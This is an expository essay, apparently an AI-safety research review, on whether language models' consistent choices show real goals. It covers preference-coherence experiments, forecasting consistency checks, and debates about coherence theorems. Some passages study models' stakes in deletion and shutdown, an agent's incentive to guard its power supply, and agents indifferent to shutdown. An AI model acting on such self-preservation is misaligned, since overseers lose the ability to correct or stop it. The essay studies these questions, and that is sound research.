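Researchers then calculate up to three numbers. Cycle probability is the share of triples of options in which the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Preference strength is the average distance of the choice probabilities from 0.5. Held-out fit is how often the scores fitted on some pairs correctly predict the model's choices on other pairs.

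The first two numbers are closely related. Suppose a model has a perfectly transitive ranking of three options, but each of its answers follows the ranking only with probability *p*. Its answers form a cycle if it gets only the comparison between the best and the worst option wrong, or if it gets only that one right. The chance of this is

*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*).

That is 25% when *p* is 0.5, 9% when *p* is 0.9, and about 1% when *p* is 0.99. Cycles can therefore become much rarer just because a model gives steadier answers, without any change in its ranking.

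### What models say they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and compared the results with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The cycle probability fell steeply as MMLU scores rose, to below 1% in the largest models. Models with higher scores also tended to have stronger preferences, and a single set of utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately.

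These results don't depend much on how the questions are asked. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, or put the question after a long programming task. The researchers also trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In the larger models, this formula predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the choices did.

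They then tested whether the models treat risk as expected utility theory requires. For each gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, they compared the utility implied by a model's choices with the average utility of the outcomes. The gap between the two was smaller, on average, in more capable models. This was also true when the question didn't state the odds, as with "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which could mean any of several candidates. For these questions, the correlation between the gap and MMLU score was about −0.68.

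To pass these tests, a model needs not only orderly preferences but also the ability to do the arithmetic for the first gamble and estimate the candidates' chances for the second. A better-informed model will do both more accurately, whatever its preferences. This links intelligence to one kind of consistency, but the link comes from the model's knowledge and arithmetic, so we can learn little from it about the model's goals.

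Nothing happens to the model as a result of its answers, so these are stated preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues checked them against open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

Models answer less consistently when they have to make trade-offs than when they only rank outcomes. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models scenarios with six kinds of stakes, including deletion, shutdown and time for leisure, and varied how much was at stake. A model that wants to avoid something should give up more to avoid it as it gets worse. Of the 48 combinations of model and stake, only 5 showed what the researchers count as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Some of those 26 may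 be models that don't care about the stake, which wouldn't be inconsistent. Still, a model can rank 500 outcomes with almost no cycles even if there is no clear amount it would give up for any of them.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* made the choices matter by requiring each model to do the task it picked. Its 20 models came from ten companies and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on a widely used intelligence index, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which score 57. In one experiment a model chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora, and then answered it. In another it chose between two pieces of professional work from a benchmark called GDPval and began on the one it had chosen. (The researchers cut off this work after a few hundred words to save money, but the model didn't know that they would.)

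Models with higher intelligence scores had lower cycle probabilities on the questions (a correlation of −0.67, with cycle probability on a logarithmic scale). Other measures of capability, such as a test of graduate-level science and a ranking based on users' votes, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for occupational tasks.

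Position bias complicates the result on cycles. The researchers placed the two options in random order and removed the effect of position when they calculated preference strength, but they counted cycles in the raw choices. Some of the biases were strong enough to create cycles by themselves. On occupational tasks, for example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1.

The researchers therefore recalculated the trend without the models most biased towards one position, those that would pick it at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive.

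| | Questions | Occupational tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models left after the exclusion | 14 | 13 |
| Correlation of cycles with intelligence score | −0.60 (*p* = 0.02) | −0.25 (*p* = 0.42) |
| The same, using ranks only | −0.43 (*p* = 0.13) | −0.22 (*p* = 0.48) |

The trend weakens on questions and largely disappears on occupational tasks. It may still exist there, because with 13 models a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35. The exclusion also removed most of the weakest models, and a correlation is harder to detect over a narrower range of capability. But the occupational tasks are not good evidence that more capable models have better-ordered preferences.

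*AI Revealed Preferences* nevertheless treats the unfiltered results as more representative. It argues that a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or an inconsistent utility function.

This is right for someone who plans to rely on the model. If a company lets a model choose its suppliers, a supplier who can influence the order of the list can influence the decision, even if the model has no conflicting desires. The argument is much weaker if the aim is to learn about the model's goals. Choices that follow position show only a habit, and the apparent cycle would vanish if the experimenter asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. The habit also varies between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option when choosing questions and the first when choosing occupational tasks.

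Mazeika and colleagues instead think that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when forced to choose. As evidence, they show that the utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders of the options. But averaging would also improve the fit if position were an ordinary bias that drowned out weak preferences, so this result doesn't show which interpretation is right.

Less position bias may be a sign of ability, since a model has to take in both options before it can compare them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models that reason before answering had much smaller position biases. Given two equally attractive occupational tasks, a reasoning model with average bias would pick the task in its favoured position about 64% of the time, compared with about 92% for a model that doesn't reason. Part of the trend may therefore come from more capable models paying better attention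 to the options.

### How the verdict depends on the axiom

Transitivity is one of several requirements economists place on a rational chooser. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, scored 12 models on six of these requirements. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and had to answer immediately with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter from the internal scores of the seven models with public weights, and estimated it from repeated answers for most of the proprietary models.

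All 12 models got perfect scores on two requirements. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk (monotonicity), and as a portfolio gradually improved, their preference passed through a point of indifference instead of jumping over it (continuity). Results on the other four requirements were mixed. The table includes the two pairs of models that differ mainly in size (8B means eight billion parameters).

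| Requirement | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Range for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: answer with one of the letters offered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 0.758 | 0.758–1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity: treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.836 | 0.269 | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.644 | 0.322 | 0.920 | 0.763 | 0.122–0.920 |

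Buchanan and Foster report transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000 in their text, but their results include a score of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random answers would score about 0.5, because the score counts only triples whose first two choices form a chain, and a random third choice agrees with the chain half the time. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position before scoring transitivity, so low position bias can't explain these high scores.

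Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option worse than both A and B should not change the odds between A and B. If the odds change by a factor of *r*, in either direction, the score is 2/(1 + *r*). For example, if a model prefers A to B by 3 to 1, and by 9 to 1 once a bad third portfolio is added, then *r* is 3 and the score is 0.5, even though the model prefers A both times. The lowest score, 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, means the odds changed by a factor of roughly fifteen.

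In both families, the larger model was more transitive but did worse on reflexivity, which was tested with identical portfolios, and on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether consistency appears to rise or fall with size therefore depends on which property is measured. Buchanan and Foster repeated the tests with two other wordings of the question, and the larger model did worse on reflexivity and independence every time. The larger Qwen model remained more transitive, but the smaller Llama model scored higher on transitivity than the larger one with one of the new wordings, 1.000 against 0.963.

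Part of the reason is that strong preferences affect the two measures in opposite ways. A more decisive model produces fewer cycles, as the *p*(1 − *p*) formula shows. But its odds are also more extreme, so any disturbance can change them by a larger factor. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk and to express it with increasing strength. The versions scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 for independence, respectively. Among the seven models with public weights, the original Llama 3.1 8B has the weakest preferences, which probably explains part of its record score of 0.920. Gemma 4 31B, which scored lowest, has the strongest.

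Buchanan and Foster's additional tests on the seven models with public weights show that position can affect the choice even when the portfolios differ. When one portfolio was plainly better, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. But when the model had to weigh a higher return against a higher risk, a choice its preferences should have decided, it picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, and when the two portfolios were about equally attractive, 42% of the time. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's argument that failures with identical portfolios are harmless because the investor gets the same thing either way and position affects the choice only when the portfolios are exactly the same.

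Another recent test gives a result closer to the one for independence. *Incoherent Values?*, which systematically varies the statements that models compare, gives GPT-5.4 Mini a coherence score of 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%, both with reasoning switched on. The paper suggests that reasoning affects coherence more than size does, and that the way companies now train small models to imitate large ones may make the small models more coherent than the large ones.

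### Consistent beliefs and accurate forecasts

Choosing between a kayak and a parrot has no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether consistent models choose well. Forecasts, however, can be checked against outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and tested whether the models with more consistent answers also forecast more accurately.

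They measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could be sure of making from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. The actual measure uses a simulated market in which prices move as the trader bets, so the profits are smaller. If the model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

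−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) ).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off by 0.1, it is about 0.057, because the same gap matters more when one probability is close to zero.

They applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight models from 2024, and compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. The forecasters often failed the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite.

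Some consistency checks predicted accuracy much better than others. The best one tested whether a forecaster's probability for P, multiplied by its probability for Q if P happens, equaled its probability for both. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. All ten checks together gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on MMLU.

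A forecaster that answers "50%" to everything passes seven of the ten checks and fails three, which helps to explain the differences. For example, it passes the check on opposites, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, but fails the check on P and Q, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the highest correlations with error, from 0.63 to 0.75. The pattern is less clear on the website questions, where one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20. Even so, a consistency check seems more informative if a forecaster that knows nothing can't pass it.

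Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to exploit them. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably so on other checks. Although more consistent models tended to forecast better, making this model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is still considerably stronger than the zero correlation that Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer found among economists.

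### What else could explain the trend

More capable models tend to have fewer preference cycles, but they may also follow instructions better, among other differences. When a model ignores the request for a single letter, the experimenter gets fewer or noisier answers, and noise creates cycles. Better instruction following can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B puts about a quarter of its probability on something other than the letters offered and its preferences are still perfectly transitive in Buchanan and Foster's main test.

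More capable models are also newer. When *AI Revealed Preferences* replaced the intelligence index with each model's release date, the correlation with cycles on questions was −0.69, about as strong as the original −0.67. The decrease in cycles could therefore be due to anything AI companies have changed over the years, including post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

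Training can change consistency without changing general ability much. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk, its score for treating identical portfolios alike rose from 0.836 to 0.994, and its transitivity rose from 0.994 to 1.000. The training rewarded this kind of consistency, and there is no reason to think the model became more intelligent. A second version, trained to be more averse to risk, also treated identical portfolios more alike, but its transitivity fell to 0.958.

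Training can also give a model its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same small model to answer like a simulated panel of US citizens, and its agreement with the panel's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Large models may also choose consistently because they repeat preferences that are common in their training texts. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. A model trained on millions of pages in which people treat falling poverty as better than a new kayak can give that answer every time.

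The existing experiments can't separate these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, which have all been through post-training, and *AI Revealed Preferences* had no access to versions from before post-training. A better experiment would test models of several sizes before and after the same post-training, ask every question in both orders, and compare models whose preferences are equally strong. If the larger models still had fewer cycles before post-training, then position bias, decisiveness and training as an assistant couldn't explain the difference, but shared training text still could.

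## Why maximising some utility function does not show that a system has a goal

If nobody fixes in advance what counts as an outcome, some utility function fits any behaviour, even that of a machine that only twitches. A system can fail a coherence test only because researchers make this decision first. Mazeika and colleagues wrote a list of 500 outcomes before they fitted utilities to a model's answers. Economists who test whether shoppers choose consistently also decide beforehand to treat four apples on Monday and four apples on Thursday as the same outcome.

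In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah built an argument on this fact in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works in the same field. Yudkowsky's view, as described in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019), is that incoherent choices waste things the agent values, and that a process strong enough to produce a very capable agent would remove any waste that people could spot. We should therefore expect such an agent to look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Shah argued against a further step that he often heard people take, which was to conclude that any such agent must have goals that it would pursue at our expense.

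### The twitching robot

The argument has two premises and a conclusion. A "history" here is the complete record of everything that happens, from beginning to end.

1. Whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

The first premise rests on a simple construction. Take any policy π that picks one action in each situation, and define

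*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in history *h* is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no policy can get more. Chance events don't change this, because *U* scores only the system's own actions.

Suppose a robot's motors follow a fixed list: left arm, right arm, pause, left arm, and so on. The construction assigns utility 1 to the histories in which the robot makes exactly those twitches and 0 to the rest, so the robot maximises utility perfectly. If random numbers drive the motors instead, the robot still maximises a function that gives every history the same utility.

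A robot that tried to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply and perhaps to build spare arms. The robot with the list has no such reason, because if someone unplugs it, it lies still, and lying still in that situation also gets the maximum score under *U*.

The second premise depends on what "goal-directed" means, and Shah relies mostly on intuition. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes him to mean things like behaving similarly across situations and gathering resources. The twitching robot does neither. It also fails the working definition used here, because writing down *U* requires already knowing the list of twitches, so *U* predicts nothing new. Dennett's lectern fails that definition for the same reason.

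If we call all behaviour goal-directed, then maximising some utility function does show that a system has a goal. But as Grace points out in her reconstruction of the argument, goal-directedness in this sense can't be a sign of danger, because not every possible behaviour endangers humanity.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that goals don't follow from utility maximisation alone. Capable systems may still have goals, and Shah thinks a superintelligent system probably would care about something.

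### Restricting what utility may depend on

A natural reply is that *U* doesn't describe a real goal, because real goals are about how the world turns out. Ngo examines this reply using an example from Yudkowsky. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, the traveller has spent $150 to end up back at the start, but if the outcomes are whole journeys, the traveller may just have wanted a round trip.

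*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) proves that the restriction is not trivial. It considers an agent that moves between states and whose utility depends only on its state at a fixed final time. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and the agent can always stay put or move to either of the others, but it always cycles from A to B to C and back to A. If this cycling is optimal, each possible last move constrains the utilities of the states.

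| Where the agent is before the last move | Where it goes | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | No state is better than B |
| B | C | No state is better than C |
| C | A | No state is better than A |

All three can hold only if the states are equally good. The agent is therefore optimal only if it doesn't care where it ends up, and then any behaviour would be optimal. The same is true if each state gives a fixed score at every step, since an agent with a favourite state would do better to stay there. The theorem's example, an agent that never moves, must also value all states equally. By contrast, an agent that heads for C from any state fits a utility function that ranks C highest.

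The test is no longer trivial, but it is still very easy to pass. A rule for the last move assigns one of three destinations to each of three starting points, which makes 27 possible rules. Only the six rules that use all three destinations fail. The other 21 leave out at least one state, so a function that gives 0 to the omitted states and 1 to the rest will fit. A random rule passes 78% of the time, and with ten states it would pass more than 99.9% of the time, so a pass means little by Bronars's standard for shopping tests. Earlier moves don't matter in this world, because the agent can reach any state in a single step. It could move aimlessly for 99 moves, go to C on the hundredth, and pass.

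The theorem also requires that the utility function not reward particular moves along the way. Without that restriction, every policy is again optimal for some utility function, as *A simple toy coherence theorem* acknowledges. It holds that coherence was always about utility over specific things, and is most informative when an agent acts now to influence something distant. One commenter objected that the theorem begs the question by assuming a utility function over outcomes, whereas decision theorists usually start from preferences and have to prove that one exists. The proof also assumes that the result of every move is certain, and it fails if the agent isn't sure which state it is in.

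Ngo doubts that the restriction is reasonable. No theorem requires agents to care about momentary states, and people often don't. Someone may want to write a book so good that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world couldn't show whether they had succeeded, because records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Keeping promises is similar, since what someone ought to do now depends on what they promised earlier.

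Nor does anyone ever return to quite the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older, with new memories and perhaps sunburn. If those details count, the traveller has never faced the same choice twice and can't have contradicted themselves. We ignore such details when we judge people. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the second offer comes with the memory of having refused the first. But the decision to ignore the memory is ours, and no axiom requires it. (Ngo later added a note doubting that his formal definitions of coherence over states and over histories were useful, but standing by the broad argument.)

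### Charging for complexity

Another approach is to allow any utility function but penalise longer ones. Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah, suggested that behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts the behaviour does so by modelling the system as a maximiser.

Suppose the robot twitches 1,000 times, left or right, in no particular pattern. A program that stores the list of twitches needs 1,000 bits and an instruction to read them out. A program that models the robot as maximising *U* needs the same 1,000 bits to specify *U*, plus instructions for finding the action with the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more, so the robot has no goal.

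Assuming a goal does shorten the description of a mouse in a maze, because one short statement covers many situations. If the maze has 100 squares and the mouse can move in four directions, a table of its moves takes 2 bits per square, or 200 bits. But the mouse changes its route when the experimenter moves the cheese, and a table covering all 100 positions of the cheese takes 20,000 bits. If we instead assume that the mouse wants the cheese, we need only a map of the walls, which takes about 200 bits, and a short routine for finding the quickest route.

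The result of this method can depend on the choice of programming language, because a maximising routine may be a single command in one language and a long program in another. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same behaviour differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for a mouse that can cope with thousands of mazes, but it could change the result for a thermostat, because "turn on below 20 °C" and "keep the room at 20 °C" are about equally short. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so in practice an observer can only compare the programs someone has thought of.

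Fernandez offered a second version, in which a system is goal-directed for a particular observer if treating it as a maximiser is that observer's best way to predict it. Most of us, for example, predict a chess program better by asking what would win than by working through its code. Shah objected that many people predict their laptop best by supposing that it wants something, yet this gives them no reason to worry that it is pursuing a goal. This is a good objection to the second version, because whether a system counts as goal-directed then depends partly on how little the observer knows about it. The objection is weaker against the first version, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on what the laptop's owner knows.

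Commenters on Shah's post argued that most strange policies are too complex for any physical machine to store. If a system receives one of two signals every second, after five minutes there are 2<sup>300</sup> (about 10<sup>90</sup>) possible histories, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store a separately chosen action for each history, so every real system's behaviour must have some regularity. But that regularity need not be a goal, since always twitching left is about as regular as behaviour can be.

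MacDermott and colleagues avoid triviality in a related way, by asking how well a goal about chosen features of the world predicts behaviour.

### Counting utility functions

A third proposal is to count how many utility functions a policy maximises, instead of asking whether it maximises any. If we label each state in the three-state world either good or bad, there are six possible labellings, excluding the two in which all three states have the same label.

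| Last move | Labellings for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| To C from anywhere | 3 of 6 |
| To B from A, to C from B or C | 1 of 6 |
| Round the cycle | 0 of 6 |

This measure gives a graded score, whereas the theorem gives only pass or fail. The scores look sensible, since the agent that always ends in the same place scores highest and the one that goes round in circles scores zero.

The scores depend on which utility functions are counted. If each state's utility is instead a random number between 0 and 1, exact ties almost never happen, so the agent that always goes to C is optimal a third of the time and the agent in the middle row never is. The scores also depend on what counts as an outcome. If whole histories count, some utility functions again rank the cycling agent's history highest, and the agent that always goes to C is optimal for no more functions than the cycling agent is.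 Some researchers therefore give extra weight to sparse goals, which reward only a few things.

All three methods avoid attributing a goal to the twitching robot by adding information that isn't in its behaviour: a list of outcomes, a language for describing goals, or a set of utility functions to count. Every measurement needs a scale, so this is no reason to reject the methods, but two observers who choose different lists, languages or sets can disagree about the same system without either being wrong.

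### A pressure towards goals

Grace accepts that any behaviour could come from a maximiser, but denies that we can therefore learn nothing about a system's behaviour from its coherence. Her first reason is that evidence doesn't have to rule anything out. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though someone could have wet it with a hose. In the same way, coherence could make some behaviours more common without making any impossible.

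Her second reason is that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent. She supposes that the twitching creature, which she names Alex, has real preferences that its twitching does not serve. An observer can still invent a utility function that every twitch maximises. But if Alex can notice that its twitching conflicts with its preferences, and can change itself, it will do so and then behave differently.

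A more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes they upgraded to get. An observer could explain these choices by saying that the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if it is trying to get good value, and weighs money differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

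Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed as well as more coherent. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is very unlikely to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. Once it has settled, it stops undoing its own work. A company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different priorities, one expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside the main business, achieves less than it would under any one of them.

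The pressure to become coherent can come from outside the agent, since a designer may remove the inconsistency or a more consistent competitor may win. But Grace doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between gambles. This agrees with the experiments, in which preference reversals could last a long time unless a trader exploited them.

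In the discussion below Grace's essay, Shah replied that he did not dispute this. Her argument starts from a system that cares about things, while he was attacking the claim that any intelligent system must care about things. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from stored expertise, would not care about anything, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did. Grace then distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strong goals, meaning choices that maximise expected utility. They agreed that coherence arguments can explain a move from weak goals to strong ones, that the size of this effect is unknown, and that getting from intelligence to weak goals requires another argument.

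Ngo raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. Grace needs preferences that exist inside the system, separately from its behaviour, but she describes them as tendencies to act in favour of certain outcomes. If preferences are tendencies to act, the triviality argument applies to them again. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. Health is real, and one could prove theorems about health points, but nobody knows what they would correspond to in a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a theorem showing doctors how to prioritise patients by health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but said that trying to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would go badly wrong.

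Grace offers a partial answer in another example. Two cars are parked in separate driveways with a couple in each. One couple is chatting happily, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but the difference between them is real and affects what happens next. This makes it plausible that internal conflict can exist without showing in present behaviour. It doesn't tell us how to find such conflict in a machine, whose parts we can't question as we could the couples. Mazeika and colleagues made one attempt to look inside, using a formula that predicts a model's utilities from its internal activity, but a formula can predict choices without identifying their cause.

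### Do the theorems require a utility function at all?

Shah and Grace assume that an agent which avoids wasting what it values must maximise some utility function. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies even this. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this.

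| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Both of the above |
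| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

The gap in the last row is the important one. Completeness fails for people like the worker torn between two cities. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with a dollar. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and argue that decision theory should be revised to guide people who have them.

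The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against incomplete preferences in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it. A trader offers the person the egg with a dollar. If they decline, the trader offers a choice between the album and the egg without the dollar. The person doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so they may decline the first offer. They don't prefer the album to the egg, so they may then take the egg. They end up with the egg alone when they could have had the egg and a dollar.

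Their preferences permit each step but require neither, and Thornley shows how to avoid the loss. The person adopts a rule never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have turned down the egg and dollar, they must take the album, which they don't object to doing.

The rule never forces anyone to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming and can plan ahead. To do so, it would have to forbid a later option for being worse than an offer they had declined, and leave only an option that was even worse. By transitivity, both later options would then be worse than the declined offer, so someone who planned ahead would have accepted that offer.

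Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume that preferences are complete, so the result affects those arguments too. If capable agents can have incomplete preferences without loss, the pumps give no reason to expect such agents to satisfy the other axioms. The pumps could still show that rationality requires those axioms.

Defenders of the theorems can reasonably reply that the rule makes the person look like a maximiser. Someone who has passed up the egg and dollar for the album, and from then on refuses the plain egg, behaves exactly as if they had ranked the album first all along. If only behaviour counts, the gap in their preferences seems to have vanished. But the ranking came from an arbitrary first choice. A second person with the same preferences might have taken the egg and dollar first, and would then appear to have the opposite ranking. Either person alone would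 appear to have complete preferences, but an observer who saw many such people, or many copies of one program, would find that no single ranking fitted them all.

Some defenders instead dispute Thornley's definition. They use "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in some way. Coherence theorems do exist by that definition, including the one about final states, but the argument for completeness is still missing. Thornley has since tried to use the gaps to design agents that have no preference about when people shut them down.

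### What consistency shows once the outcomes are fixed

Ngo concludes that formal coherence is no use for predicting real behaviour, and prefers to speak of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. The problems don't justify going that far. Choosing which outcomes count takes judgement, as does choosing what to measure in any experiment, but other people can check that the choice was made before the data were collected. For example, shoppers do violate GARP when the goods are defined in advance as apples and pears, but no purchases could violate it if the experimenter were free to decide afterwards that an apple on the second day was a different good from an apple on the first.

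If the outcomes are fixed in advance and a system chooses consistently among them, then one ranking of those outcomes accounts for its choices. How much this tells us depends on how often a system without goals would also have chosen consistently. It still doesn't show that the ranking guides the system. A shopper who always presses the left-hand button, which happens to deliver apples, fits a utility function that counts apples. An observer who concluded that the shopper was pursuing apples would discover the mistake only by moving the apples to the right-hand button.

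An inconsistent record of choices is just as ambiguous. The system may have no stable ranking, or it may care about something the observer did not list, as with the animal choosing between feeding patches in winter. It may also have gaps in its preferences, which Thornley has shown need not leave it worse off.

The traveller who paid $150 to go round in a circle might have wanted the trip or might have been confused. A utility function over whole journeys fits the trip in both cases, so the original choices can't distinguish them, but further choices can. If someone adds up the three fares and offers the same trip again the next day, a traveller who enjoyed it may well go, while a confused one will stay at home.

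## Whether a language model's consistent choices come from one set of goals

A language model's answers can fit one utility function on every pair of outcomes researchers ask about without reflecting a goal. Some function nearly always fits, and a ranking of 500 outcomes may only show how the model answers one type of question. If the ranking reflects a goal, it should persist when the options change slightly, and it should affect what the model does when nobody asks it to choose. Recent experiments have tested both predictions, and the results mostly count against a single set of goals.

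### Strengthening one option

Suppose a model prefers a decent generator to a bicycle, and an excellent generator to the decent one. It should then prefer the excellent generator to the bicycle. If it chooses the bicycle instead, its preferences are circular.

*Incoherent Values?* tests this idea. The researchers took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and built a seven-step "value ladder" around each. Step 4 is the original statement, steps 1 to 3 weaken one of its desirable features, and steps 5 to 7 strengthen that feature. The researchers asked the model to choose between every step and each of the same 30 statements, ten times in each order. A step's win rate against a statement is the share of those 20 answers in which the model chose the step.

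A curve of seven win rates passes if it never falls from one step to the next. The paper gives these examples:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The lower curve fails only because of the small drop at step 5. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that pass. The researchers also counted the curves with a statistically significant upward trend, even if they dipped along the way.

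| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

When GPT-5.4 had to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the higher one at least 99% of the time, so the low scores don't come from misunderstanding the ladders. It contradicted its own ranking only when it compared the steps with something else.

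But the test is very strict. If a model picks each of two neighbouring steps half the time, purely at random, then with 20 answers per step the higher step will come out behind in about 44% of cases. Chance probably matters less here, because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. However, a direct choice between two steps shows only which is better, not by how much. Where neighbouring steps are nearly equal, a slight shift in how the model reads the comparison could reverse their order.

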